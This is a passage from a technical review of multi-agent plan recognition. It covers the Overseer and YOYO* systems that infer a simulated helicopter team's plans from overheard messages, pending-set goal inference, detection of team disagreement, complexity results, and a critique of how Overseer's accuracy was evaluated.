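Separate values of μ for each agent cannot express such a prediction. Suppose eight pilots are equally likely to arrive first and only the first sends a message, so each pilot has a μ of 1/8. An observer that treated the pilots as independent would calculate the chance of hearing from none of them as (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or 0.34, when it is zero. The full version of Overseer therefore defines μ as the probability that at least one member of a team will send a message when the team changes plan. In this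 example that probability is 1, so silence from all eight pilots shows that none of them has arrived.

The same reasoning applies when Overseer hears that the flight team has begun Fly-Flight-Plan. After a few minutes, the team might still be flying or might already be at the landing zone. If at least one member always announces the change, continued silence means the team is still flying. Based on elapsed time alone, Overseer would by then have concluded that the team was probably at the landing zone.

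The observer could work out these predictions from the agents' communication policy if it knew the costs and probabilities the agents used. Kaminka and colleagues argue that it only needs to approximate the policy's results. They did this by rote learning, using the record of announced plans described earlier. Each rule took effect as soon as Overseer had heard one example.

To test the learning separately, they turned off the timing model and counted the hypotheses left after each exchange of messages. A run had between 22 and 45 exchanges, each with one to a dozen broadcasts. Learning during the run helped only a little, because some exchanges came late or happened only once, so what was learned from them came too late to use. Rules learned from one earlier run and applied unchanged to other runs reduced the number of hypotheses significantly.

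An observer that learns by rote treats one example as proof of a fixed habit, so it ignores the possibility that an agent announced a change once but will not do so again. A more cautious observer could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary announcement and one imaginary silence to the counts. One announcement in one opportunity would then give a μ of 2/3, and ten in ten would give 11/12. The observer would draw weaker conclusions from silence at first and stronger ones as the evidence built up.

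A crash can also make an agent silent. *Silence* (2018), a study of networked computers that share information by not sending messages, addresses this problem with groups it calls silent choirs. If at most two computers can crash, and three would each have sent a message had something happened, crashes alone cannot explain why all three are silent. The evacuation team's predictions lack this protection when only the first pilot to arrive sends a message. If that pilot crashes on arrival, or the observer misses its one message, the silence looks the same as if nobody had arrived.

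### An expected action that fails to appear

Silence can also help an observer who, unlike Overseer's operator, does not know the agent's goal. Goldman and colleagues built their 1999 model of plan recognition around this use of silence. The earlier systems of Kautz and Allen and of Charniak and Goldman could not handle it because they had no way to represent that an action had not happened yet. They could only leave open whether the action had happened, or assert that it had not happened and never would.

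The model describes how an agent carries out its plans. The agent starts by choosing one or more goals and a method for each. The actions it can then take immediately form the pending set. The agent picks one and performs it. That action leaves the set, any actions that had been waiting for it join, and the agent picks again. Goldman and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent is equally likely to pick any pending action. The observer reasons backwards from the actions it sees to the goals and pending sets that could have produced them.

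In their example, an operator on a space station opens a panel and starts a generator to produce more power. To produce more oxygen, the operator does the same two things and then starts the oxygen generator. An observer who has seen only the first two steps cannot yet tell which plan the operator is following. If the operator then turns to other tasks and the oxygen generator stays off, the power plan becomes the better explanation.

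A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that the operator has exactly one of the two goals, each with probability 1/2, and always has one unrelated task waiting, with a new one replacing each that is completed. Under the oxygen plan, the operator can either start the oxygen generator or do the unrelated task, and picks the unrelated task with probability 1/2. Under the power plan, which is already complete, only the unrelated task is pending, so the operator picks it with probability 1. Each unrelated action therefore halves the odds of the oxygen plan.

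| Unrelated actions seen | Odds, oxygen to power | Probability of the oxygen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 1/9 |

In the full example, the operator may have both the power and oxygen goals, and may also want to raise the temperature. After the first two actions, the model gives each of these two goals a probability of 0.64. The operator then checks the temperature and raises the thermostat. The probability of the oxygen goal falls to 0.48 and then 0.31, while the probability of the power goal rises to 0.74 and then 0.83. The odds on oxygen roughly halve each time here too, from about 1.8 to 0.9 to 0.5.

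The halving comes from the assumption that the operator picks at random. If the air were running out, the operator would surely start the oxygen generator next, so a single unrelated action would almost rule out the oxygen plan. An operator in no hurry might leave it for later. If the chance of picking the generator were 1 in 10 each time, three unrelated actions would reduce the probability of the oxygen plan from 0.50 to 0.42. Goldman and colleagues suggest a refinement in which an action becomes more likely the longer it has been pending. Three unrelated actions would then reduce the probability more than they do under a constant chance of 1 in 10.

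The calculation also assumes that the observer would have seen the operator start the oxygen generator. Geib and Goldman later dropped this assumption, pointing out that some actions are easier to hide than others. An intruder is far more likely to scan a computer unnoticed than to shut it down unnoticed. If the observer on the space station had a 1 in 10 chance of missing the start of the oxygen generator, three unrelated actions would reduce the probability of the oxygen plan to 0.18 instead of 0.11. No number of unrelated actions would reduce it below 1/11, because the operator might have started the generator unseen.

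The pending-set model updates its probabilities only when the agent acts. If the operator left the room for an hour, the oxygen plan would remain as likely as before, because the model does not track elapsed time. Overseer updates its probabilities at every tick, even if no agent sends a message. The pending-set model uses missing actions to infer an agent's goal, while Overseer uses missing messages to infer how far a team has got with a plan it is known to be following. If a pilot does not announce a landing, Overseer raises the probability that the pilot is still flying, but does not lower the probability that the pilot intends to land.

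According to Kaminka and colleagues, Goldman's model draws a conclusion from a missing observation when later ones appear, whereas Overseer treats the predicted message as still to come and draws no further conclusion if another message comes instead. This is true of Overseer when its predictions are certain. With a μ of 0.9, however, only a tenth of the finished share passes silently to the next step, so any hypothesis in which the agent skipped an expected announcement starts with less belief. Suppose the transports usually announce that they are leaving the pick-up point, and the observer has not heard them do so. If it then hears an ambiguous land-troops message, it will give less weight to the set-down than it would if they usually left without announcing it.

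## How does one agent's message reveal what its teammates are doing?

When the agent that handled the commander's input told the task force to terminate determine-number-of-helos, it meant to change what its teammates were doing. If they received the message and acted on it, they all stopped that plan at about the same moment. The version of Overseer with a separate recogniser for each agent would have updated its beliefs about the sender only. It had to infer what each of the other agents was doing only from that agent's own rare messages and a poor model of durations, and its average accuracy was below 4%.

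Kaminka and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption that the agents are independent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* defines two agents' choices as independent when their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the observer gives each of four transport pilots a probability of 0.5 of having reached the landing zone. If the pilots were independent, there would be a probability of about 0.06 that all four were there and 0.88 that only some were. Pilots who fly as a team are far more likely to be all there or all still on the way. Overseer's later version instead assumes that agents who are supposed to act together do so.

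### Roles and coherence

A role is the part of the team's work that a particular agent or subteam is responsible for. An escort pilot at the landing zone should choose Escort-Operations, not Transport-Operations. An observer who knows the pilot's subteam can rule out Transport-Operations without hearing a message, but would otherwise have to divide its belief between the two plans.

Coherence is the assumption that team members agree on which joint plan they are executing. It applies at every level of the team hierarchy. For example, the transports agree on Transport-Operations, and the transports and escorts together agree on Landing-Zone-Maneuvers. Within those joint plans, each agent still chooses its own steps.

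Suppose the observer believes that the whole flight team is executing Fly-Flight-Plan, and one transport pilot then announces the start of Transport-Operations. By coherence, the other transports have started it too. Transport-Operations is part of Landing-Zone-Maneuvers, which the transports and escorts carry out jointly, so the observer can infer that the escorts have also moved on to Landing-Zone-Maneuvers and are now executing their part of it, Escort-Operations.

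The observer can make this inference because the operator's script shows which plans are joint and who carries them out.

### Counting the hypotheses

Suppose that each of N agents could be executing any of M plans. A hypothesis about the whole team assigns one plan to each agent, so there are M<sup>N</sup> possible hypotheses. In a coherent hypothesis, all the agents have the same plan, so choosing one agent's plan determines the others. There are therefore at most M coherent hypotheses. With 40 plans and 11 agents, at most 40 of the 40<sup>11</sup> (about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>) possible hypotheses are coherent.

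The same argument works when the evidence has already ruled out some plans. Let k<sub>i</sub> be the number of plans still possible for agent i. The number of combinations is then

k<sub>1</sub> × k<sub>2</sub> × … × k<sub>N</sub>,

but a plan gives a coherent hypothesis only if it is possible for every agent. The number of coherent hypotheses therefore cannot exceed the smallest k<sub>i</sub>. Suppose ten agents each have five possible plans and the eleventh has just announced a plan that fits only one place in the hierarchy. Nearly 10 million combinations remain, but at most one of them is coherent. This is why a single message can settle so much.

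The proof treats the team as a single unit, and the bound can fail when subteams work in parallel. If the transports could be at any of six steps of Transport-Operations and the escorts at any of six steps of Escort-Operations, there would be 36 coherent combinations. Overseer avoids listing them by storing a separate belief for each of the 12 steps, so it can estimate how far each subteam has progressed, but it doesn't store which transport steps tend to go with which escort steps.

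Kaminka and colleagues considered keeping the separate recognisers and linking them. This would require a link between every pair of agents for each joint plan, or 2,200 links for 11 agents and 40 joint plans, and exact inference would still have to handle exponentially many combinations. They instead wrote YOYO\*, an algorithm that represents only the coherent hypotheses.

### One plan hierarchy for the whole team

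YOYO\* keeps a single copy of the plan hierarchy, however many agents there are. The variable X<sub>t</sub> now means that every agent in the team responsible for plan X is executing X at tick t. The transition probability π(W,X), previously the probability that one agent would move from W to X, is now the probability that the whole team will do so together. The message probability μ(W,X) is the probability that at least one member will announce the change.

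The new meaning also changes how belief passes down the hierarchy. In a single agent's hierarchy, two first steps under the same plan are alternatives, so Overseer divides the plan's probability between them. In the team's hierarchy, different subteams carry out Transport-Operations and Escort-Operations at the same time. If the flight team has a 0.4 probability of being in Landing-Zone-Maneuvers, the transports have the same probability of being in Transport-Operations, and so do the escorts of being in Escort-Operations. Dividing the 0.4 would give each subteam 0.2, as if only one of them operated at the landing zone. YOYO\* therefore copies belief to different subteams and divides it only when one subteam has a choice of first steps.

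If no message arrives during a tick, YOYO\* moves belief forward in time as the single-agent version does, except for this copying. To illustrate what happens when a message does arrive, using invented figures, suppose the team announced Fly-Flight-Plan several minutes ago and the observer has heard nothing since. The observer gives a probability of 0.6 to the team still flying and 0.4 to its having reached the landing zone. A transport pilot then announces the start of Transport-Operations.

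| Plan | Carried out by | Before the message | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-Flight-Plan | Flight Team | 0.6 | 0 |
| Landing-Zone-Maneuvers | Flight Team | 0.4 | 1 |
| Transport-Operations | Transport | 0.4 | 1 |
| Escort-Operations | Escort | 0.4 | 1 |
| First step of Escort-Operations | Escort | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Later step of Escort-Operations | Escort | 0.1 | 0.25 |

YOYO\* first sorts the tick's messages by whether they announce the start or the end of a plan. It counts messages from several agents announcing the same plan as one piece of evidence. It then looks up the sender's team and considers only the changes of plan open to that team. Here the message fits only one place in the hierarchy, so the belief in Transport-Operations rises to 1. If it had fitted several, YOYO\* would have weighted them by μ, π and the belief in each blocked predecessor, as before. When it normalises the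 results, it treats two plans as competitors only if the same team would have to choose between them, so an escort could announce Escort-Operations in the same tick without lowering the belief in Transport-Operations.

The algorithm then climbs to the parent plan, Landing-Zone-Maneuvers, and raises its probability to 1 as well. Fly-Flight-Plan falls to 0 because the same flight team cannot be executing both. Since Landing-Zone-Maneuvers belongs to a larger team than Transport-Operations does, YOYO\* next goes down the parent's other branch to bring the escorts into line. For each plan Y in that branch, it calculates

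new belief in Y = (old belief in Y / old belief in Y's parent) × new belief in Y's parent.

This gives 0.4/0.4 × 1 = 1 for Escort-Operations and 0.3/0.4 × 1 = 0.75 for its first step. YOYO\* then climbs again, to Execute-Mission and Evacuate, which already had a probability of 1. The algorithm is named for this movement up and down.

The downward formula keeps each step's old share of its parent, which is sometimes wrong. Transport-Operations is one of the first steps of Landing-Zone-Maneuvers, so if the transports have only just started it, the escorts have only just arrived too and should be on their first step. YOYO\* still assigns a probability of 0.25 to a later step. The formula also divides zero by zero when the old belief in the parent was zero, as it is when agents always announce that they have reached the landing zone. Treating the parent as a plan that has just begun, and passing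 its belief to its first steps, would solve both problems in this example.

Another mistake in the published pseudocode is that the upward pass sets a parent's belief equal to that of the child it has just processed. If a message fitted two steps of one subteam under the same parent, with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14, the parent's belief would be one of those values instead of their sum, 1. The upward pass should add the beliefs for one subteam's alternative steps, but it should not add beliefs across different subteams.

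### When teammates disagree

YOYO\* cannot represent a team whose members are executing conflicting joint plans. If it had been monitoring Tambe's early helicopter company when the commander flew home alone, it would have had to assign the whole company to one plan or the other. The same kind of split can occur when a message fails to reach one teammate. If YOYO\* overhears that message, it infers that the whole team has switched to the new plan, including the teammate that never received it.

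Two agents can still be coherent while working through different sequences of individual steps, each at its own pace, as long as both sequences belong to the same joint plan.

An observer that considers only coherent hypotheses may still detect a disagreement, because no coherent hypothesis will fit the evidence. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) worked out how reliable this is. They measured a hypothesis's coherence as the number of agents divided by the number of different plans it assigns them. For three helicopters, the value is 3 if they share one plan, 1.5 if they have two plans and 1 if each has its own. The observer picks the most coherent hypothesis that fits what it sees, and reports a disagreement only if that hypothesis contains more than one plan.

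In one example, two attack helicopters and a scout fly to a way-point. The attackers should land there and wait while the scout flies ahead to look for the enemy. Any pilot who fails to notice the way-point keeps flying. Each of the three pilots may or may not notice it, which gives eight combinations, and the team disagrees in six of them. An attacker watching its teammates detected four of the six disagreements and raised no false alarms. It missed the two cases in which the attackers agreed with each other but not with the scout, because the scout flies under either plan and the attacker assumed that the scout agreed with it.

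Kaminka and Tambe proved that this method never raises a false alarm in a team without separate subteam plans, provided that the observer's candidates for each agent always include its true plan. If the agents agree, the hypothesis that they agree fits the evidence, and no other hypothesis can be more coherent. Picking the least coherent hypothesis instead detects every disagreement, but in the example it also raised an alarm in both cases where the pilots agreed. No deterministic rule based on coherence alone can avoid both false alarms and missed disagreements. If an agent behaves identically under two plans, the observer has the same candidates whether or not the agent agrees with its teammates, so the rule must produce the same result in both situations.

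An observer can learn more by using the two policies together. A disagreement certainly exists if even the most coherent hypothesis contains one, and certainly does not if even the least coherent contains none. Using both policies, the attacker had to check only four of the eight cases by other means, rather than all eight when it used only the least coherent hypothesis. A second observer can also help. The scout detected both disagreements that the attacker missed, because attackers land under one plan and fly under the other.

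Kaminka and Bowling (2002), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, adapted YOYO\* to this task and ran the result, YOYO, on simulated teams of up to 3,000 agents. In one of their examples, a robot soccer team plays while the game is running and stands still during interruptions. Suppose a defender believes the game has stopped but sees a forward running towards the opponents' goal. The forward's behaviour fits only the playing plan, but the defender is following the interruption plan, and the whole team should be following the same one. No coherent hypothesis covers both, so YOYO reports a disagreement. It cannot identify the agents involved, because it never represents their plans separately.

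An eavesdropper is in a weaker position than the defender because it has no plan of its own to compare with the others, and it usually can't tell that an agent has missed a message until that agent next sends one. Kaminka and colleagues say that YOYO\* can detect many disagreements if a designer adds a few checks, but their tests measured how accurately it followed the team, not how many disagreements it detected. Agents can also agree without making progress. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three helicopters will wait indefinitely.

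### When the observer does not know the teams

YOYO\* needs a team hierarchy, which Overseer's operator had already written. Other observers may not know who is on which team when agents form teams, split up and join new ones. There are 678,570 ways to divide 11 agents into teams, and about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> for 20 agents.

Sukthankar and Sycara (2008), in *Hypothesis Pruning and Ranking for Large Plan Recognition Problems*, added two kinds of event to the plan library: splits, in which some members leave a team to carry out their own plan, and recruitments, in which a team waits until enough free agents have joined it. The observer doesn't see either event directly and has to infer both from changes in team size.

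Their program uses two lookup tables to discard plans before matching the rest in detail. One lists the plans that could produce each pair of consecutive behaviours. The other pairs a team's last behaviour before a split with the first behaviour of the subteam that leaves, and lists the plans the subteam could be following. Evidence about one group therefore narrows down the plans of another, much as in YOYO\*. In simulations with 100 agents and about a dozen plans running at once, the work hardly increased as the plan library grew, whereas without the tables it grew in proportion to the library.

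If sensors misread some behaviours, this pruning can discard the correct plan. Sukthankar and Sycara therefore also tried ranking the plans by how many of the observed pairs each could explain. Even when half of the observations could be wrong, the correct plan ranked about fifth out of 100 on average.

The pruning method can delete a correct plan when the observer misses a change of behaviour, although the paper argues that such gaps are harmless because they cannot cause a deletion. One of the paper's example plans consists of A, then either B or C, then D. If the observer misses B, it sees A followed directly by D. This plan never produces that pair, so the table rejects the correct plan. An eavesdropper that misses most changes of state would see such false pairs constantly.

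The method also assumes that each team's membership is known. When teams stay physically apart, an observer can group agents by position. *Activity Recognition for Dynamic Multi-agent Teams* (Sukthankar and Sycara, 2011) addresses the harder case of identifying changing teams from their movements. An eavesdropper can't see positions, but it may have messages that name their sender and the team meant to receive them, as those in the evacuation log do.

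To study how hard it is to work out the teams and their plans together, Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, represented the record of agents' actions as a grid, with a column for each agent, a row for each time step and an action in every cell. A team plan is a smaller grid that fits the record wherever the same actions appear in consecutive rows, in any choice of columns. The observer must cover every cell exactly once with plans from a plan library, and prefers the cover with the highest total value.

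In the example, four agents act for four steps. Agents 1 and 2 work together in the first step while agent 4 works alone, and then the three carry out a three-step plan together. Agent 3 works alone throughout and performs the same two-step plan twice. These five pieces cover all 16 cells, one for each agent at each step.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem with that property. Their proof uses exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. In exact cover, one must choose from a list of a set's subsets so that every element is included exactly once. They turn each element into an agent with its own distinctive sequence of actions, and each subset into a team plan combining those agents' sequences. Any method that always divides the agents into teams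 would therefore solve exact cover too. The result holds even if every team has three members. With one agent and the same kind of library, the problem is easy.

Recognizing agents' plans can be much easier when teams are fixed. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives efficient algorithms for several such cases, including teams of at most two agents and agents whose social links form a simple chain. If the teams can change, the problem is NP-complete even for the chain. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) shows that when there is no fixed limit on the number of agents, the problem is NP-complete even if the record covers only one time step.

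These results are for the worst case, and a program may do much better on ordinary cases. The 2010 program abandons a partial answer once that answer can no longer beat the best one found so far. Banerjee and Kraemer (2011), in *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, did better in two test domains by generating places where a plan might fit only as the search needed them, instead of listing them all at the start.

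The grid in the 2010 version has no empty cells. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition with Partial Team Traces and Plan Libraries* (Zhuo and Li, 2011) introduced MARS, a system that allows gaps in both the record and the library. *Action-Model Based Multi-agent Plan Recognition* (Zhuo, Yang and Kambhampati, 2012) replaced the library with a description of what each action requires and changes. Its system, DARE, also needs the starting situation and a list of possible goals. DARE puts two agents in the same team if one creates or removes a condition that the other's actions depend on.

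For instance, one hoist lifts block C off block B, a second hoist picks up B and stacks it on A, and the first then puts C back on top of B. The record omits the second hoist picking up B, but DARE infers it because the hoist could not otherwise have stacked the block. Since each hoist depends on the other, DARE puts them in one team.

DARE and MARS both identified every set of team plans correctly when given complete records of 60 agents. Their accuracy fell as Zhuo and colleagues deleted up to half of the actions. MARS handled large gaps better, partly because its library contained every plan it had to recognise. With 30% of the actions missing, DARE did worse than MARS on small groups but better on large ones.

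*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* also uses no plan library. It runs a planner to test which goals each possible team could be pursuing. With the stricter of its two pruning methods, it needed an average of 1.05 new plans per goal at each time step in a block-stacking task, compared with 0.56 for a single agent. Such programs suit an observer who can see most of what the agents do but does not know how they are organised. Overseer's operator, by contrast, knew the teams and their plans but heard little from the agents.

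## How accurate was monitoring by overhearing?

Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on ten runs of the simulated evacuation, labelled A to J. Each run lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and the team completed its mission every time. At 22 to 45 points in each run, the researchers compared the team's true state with the hypothesis that Overseer ranked most likely. They scored each hypothesis as right or wrong and averaged the scores for each run.

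### What each kind of knowledge added

The researchers compared five versions of the program, each using different knowledge. They published the results as a bar chart, with exact figures only for the main ones.

| Knowledge used | How the program chose its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, with a separate model of each agent | Most likely state of each agent | Under 4% on average |
| Coherence | At random among the coherent hypotheses | 15 to 30 percentage points higher |
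| Coherence and timing | Most likely coherent hypothesis | Well above coherence alone |
| Coherence and predicted messages | At random among the hypotheses left | Higher than with coherence and timing, except in runs B and J |
| Coherence, timing and predicted messages | Most likely hypothesis left | 84% on average, from 72% (run E) to 97% (run I) |

The score of under 4% may make the separate models look worse than they were. The models produced a team state by combining the most likely state of each agent. If an answer counted only when it was right about all 11 agents, and errors were independent, a program that was right about each agent 75% of the time would score 0.75<sup>11</sup>, or about 4%. Kaminka and colleagues do not say how they scored a team state that was right for some agents and wrong for others.

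Coherence raised accuracy even though the program then guessed at random, but most of the guesses were still wrong.

Predicting messages usually helped more than estimating durations. Timing let the program make an informed choice, but often among 10 to 20 hypotheses. The predictions often ruled out all but one or two, and a random choice between two is right half the time. The two methods also worked well together, because the timing model could choose between the hypotheses the predictions left. In all ten runs, coherence with both methods was more accurate than coherence with either alone. In one run from Kaminka and colleagues' 2000 tests of Overseer's precursor, adding the predictions to coherence and timing cut the number of errors by slightly more than half.

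### Why runs B and J were different

In runs B and J, combining coherence with timing worked better than combining it with predicted messages. Kaminka and colleagues found that these runs had relatively more failures, in which agents crashed or didn't respond. The team was sending messages about the failures, so predictions learned from successful runs no longer ruled out many hypotheses, and the program had to guess among the rest. In run J, the steps also happened to take close to their average time, which helped the timing model.

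This explanation is incomplete. Agents also failed in some other runs, but without the same loss of accuracy, and in run C the timing model did relatively well although nothing had failed. The researchers suggest that differences between missions and the load on the computers also affected the results.

Failures are also what an operator most needs to know about. Kaminka and colleagues reported in 2001 that Overseer had sometimes detected failures they had not anticipated from a delayed or missing message, but they did not count how many it caught or missed. The team completed its mission in all ten runs, so the results do not show how accurate Overseer would be during a mission that failed.

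### Hiding a tenth of the messages

For the test with lost messages, the researchers took runs E, I and J and hid a random 10% of the messages from Overseer, three times for each run. They also lowered the probability of each predicted message to 0.9.

Accuracy hardly changed in run E and fell by less than 8% in run I. It fell by slightly more than 10% in run J, where the predictions had already been less useful. The choice of hidden messages made little difference, and all three trials of run I gave the same accuracy.

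Random losses are a fairly mild test because some messages were redundant. When several agents sent messages at once, they nearly always named the same plan. If two agents announce the same change and each message has a 1 in 10 chance of being lost, Overseer misses both only 1 time in 100. But a network failure lasting a minute could remove the whole exchange. The researchers also gave Overseer the exact rate of loss, which an operator would have to estimate. The team still received every message, so the losses did not cause disagreements within it that would have undermined the assumption of coherence.

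### Comparison with people

Kaminka and colleagues also gave runs E, I and J to five novices and one expert. The novices were familiar with hierarchical control structures but not with the evacuation or with monitoring by overhearing. For each run they received a printed book of the overheard messages. The time since each message was sent was printed below it, and the novice wrote down what the team was doing at that moment, or what each subteam or agent was doing if their activities differed. The novices also had the plan hierarchy, the team hierarchy and the average durations of the steps.

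The novices could take as long as they liked but could not look ahead or change earlier answers. A vague answer, such as saying the team was somewhere within Fly-Flight-Plan, counted as wrong.

The novices averaged about 60% accuracy and did not exceed 70% in any run. The expert generally scored at least 15 percentage points higher. Overseer was more accurate than the expert in runs I and J but much less accurate in run E, where it scored 72%. The expert's accuracy was about the same in all three runs, while Overseer's rose and fell with the novices'.

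The expert was the paper's first author, who already knew these three runs. This makes Overseer's better results in runs I and J more impressive, but it makes the expert's better result in run E hard to interpret. The novices also struggled with run E, so its messages or durations were probably unusually misleading. The expert may have done better because of a deeper understanding of the agents, or may have remembered what happened. An expert who had never seen the runs could have settled the question, but the researchers say that training one would have taken too long.

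The choice of runs also affected the comparison. Overseer had done worst in run E and best in run I, so it was likely to compare badly with a consistent expert in E and well in I.

The novices' reference material did not include the predictions learned from earlier runs, which were one of Overseer's main advantages. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people and AI systems on the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. Here, that would mean giving the novices a list of the changes the team usually announced. Their scores show that the task is hard for a newcomer, but not how much of Overseer's lead came from better reasoning. Five people are also too few for a precise average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, warns that small samples produce noisy human baselines.

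### How far the results generalise

All the accuracy figures come from one application. The researchers had partly built versions of Overseer for simulated battles and robot soccer, but had not yet measured their accuracy. They describe the ten runs as "a sample of our actual runs" but don't explain how they chose the sample.

The plan library was also known to be correct, so the 84% does not apply to an observer who has to guess the agents' plans or the structure of their team.

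Training and testing may also not have been kept separate. When the researchers demonstrated learning, the predictions came from run G. If they used the same predictions in the main test, run G was no longer a fair test of them. It is unclear which version of the program produced the results. The 2001 and 2002 papers both report an average of 84% for runs A to J, although the published rule for handling start messages changed between the two papers.

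The researchers claimed statistical confidence of more than 99.999% in 2001 and, for four runs in 2000, more than 99.999999%. The 2000 figure came from comparing the results within each run. But answers from the same run are not independent, since an observer who loses track of the team may stay wrong for several comparisons in a row. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust for such grouped results. If the results within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as only one observation.

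The full combination beat coherence and timing in all ten runs, which shows a clear benefit even if each run counts only once. If the full combination were no better, it would have an even chance of winning each run and would win all ten only 1 time in 1,024.

The average of 84% is less certain. Scores in the ten runs spanned 25 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 8 points if they are roughly normally distributed. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 90% for runs of the same kind. This interval is only a rough guide, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard methods for grouped data tend to underestimate uncertainty when there are few groups. Three runs are far too few to decide whether Overseer or the expert was better.

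### What the accuracy score leaves out

The score is the percentage of comparisons Overseer got right, which can differ from the percentage of time it was right. The number of comparisons in each run matches the number of message exchanges, so a long silence probably counted no more than a short one. Suppose Overseer was right in 25 of 30 comparisons during a 15-minute run. It would have been wrong for at most half a minute if the five errors fell in six-second silences, but for up to ten minutes if they fell in two-minute silences.

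All errors also counted equally. Placing the transports one step too early counted as much as confusing the pick-up with the set-down, though only the second error would mislead an operator about whether the civilians were safe. Separate scores for each level of the plan hierarchy would show how serious the errors were.

The way ties are scored can also affect measured accuracy. Overseer's researchers broke ties at random, so a tie between the right hypothesis and one other scored half a point on average. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) counts a goal as recognised only if it alone has the highest probability. Under that rule, the same tie would score zero, and the version with coherence and predicted messages but no timing would have scored much lower.

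Top-hypothesis accuracy also uses the probabilities only to identify the most likely hypothesis. But operators need to know how far to trust an answer, and one of their questions was how likely a subteam was to fail. For this, the probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that hypotheses given a probability of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time.

Overseer's probabilities may have been unreliable, both because its timing model fit the real durations poorly and because its rote-learned predictions could give the true state a probability of 0 if the agents skipped a usual announcement.

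A proper scoring rule measures the quality of the probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes it as a score on which a forecaster does best by predicting the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score,

Σ<sub>i</sub> (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to hypothesis i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that hypothesis is true and 0 if it is not. Another is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true hypothesis. Lower is better for both.

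The table compares four imaginary observers who always choose between two hypotheses. Each observer's top hypothesis is right 84% of the time.

| Probability given to the top hypothesis | Average Brier score | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Always 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Always 1 | 0.32 | Infinite |
| 0.98 in half the cases (right 98% of the time) and 0.70 in the rest (right 70% of the time) | 0.23 | 0.35 |

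The observer who always says 0.84 is calibrated but doesn't warn the operator which answers are likely to be wrong. The last observer is also calibrated and does warn the operator, so it scores better on both measures. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a standard way to split the Brier score that separates calibration (reliability) from the ability to distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones (resolution).

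Some later research on inferring goals uses this kind of score. *HiVAE* (2026) tests models that predict someone's destination from the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the journey. The models assign probabilities to 3,185 possible destinations, and the Brier score shows how quickly their predictions improve. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) recruited 120 people to infer the goal of a human-robot team and paid them bonuses based on a version of the Brier score, to give them a reason to report their uncertainty honestly.

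A similar test of Overseer would record the true state at every tick and score the probabilities at regular intervals, including during long silences. It would use new runs from several applications, and Overseer would learn its predictions only from other runs. It would also score forecasts, since the published tests covered only what the team was doing at the time. For example, Overseer could estimate every minute how likely each subteam was to fail within the next five minutes. Checking those estimates would require enough runs in which subteams failed.

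## How are unseen actions filled in when the record has gaps?

Overseer updates its beliefs at each clock tick, using the team's habits, without listing the steps that agents took between two messages. But many records have no useful clock. A computer log, for example, may list some of an intruder's actions in order without showing how many others came between them. The observer then has to consider possible execution traces, which are full sequences of actions, including unseen ones.

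An execution trace fits the record if it contains all the observed actions in the observed order, with any number of other actions before, between or after them. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) gives the example of the trace a, b, c, d, e, a. It fits a record of b, d, a but not one of b, d, c, because no c comes after the d. Usually many traces fit, and the observer needs a way to find them and decide which are likely.

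### Completing the record from a plan library

Geib and Goldman use a plan library for computer intruders. To steal information, an intruder scans the system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains root (administrator) privileges, copies the data and cleans up. To commit vandalism, the intruder scans, breaks in, changes a web page and cleans up. A third goal, gathering information about the system, also involves a scan. Cleaning up deletes the event logs, which is a visible side effect.

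The observer can infer some unseen actions because recorded actions require them. If the record shows an intruder gaining root privileges but no break-in, a break-in must have happened, with a scan before it. If the record shows someone gaining root and then changing a web page, the observer can infer two scans and two break-ins, because no single goal in the library includes both actions.

An observer can infer other unseen actions from their side effects. If the record shows a scan, a break-in and then deleted logs, the intruder must have cleaned up between the break-in and the report of the deletion. This inference requires sensors to report each change only once, since a duplicate report would look like a second clean-up.

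In Geib and Goldman's main example, the observer has only two reports, a break-in followed by deleted logs, and allows for at most three unseen actions. Two of these must have happened, a scan before the break-in and a clean-up before the logs were deleted. That leaves room for one more, which gives nine possible traces.

| Extra unseen action | Number of traces | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
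| A second scan | 4 | Any two of the three goals together |
| Gaining root privileges | 2 | Theft |
| Changing a web page | 2 | Vandalism |

An intruder could have gained root privileges either before cleaning up or after the logs were gone, which gives the two traces. The same applies to changing a web page. Geib and Goldman do not list the four traces with a second scan. There are four if nothing can happen between the clean-up and the deletion report, and if two traces that both begin with two scans count separately because in each a different scan prepares for the break-in.

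The program then computes the pending sets for each trace and uses them to calculate the probability of each goal. Theft and vandalism are equally likely because the same number of traces supports each. Either one combined with information gathering is much less likely.

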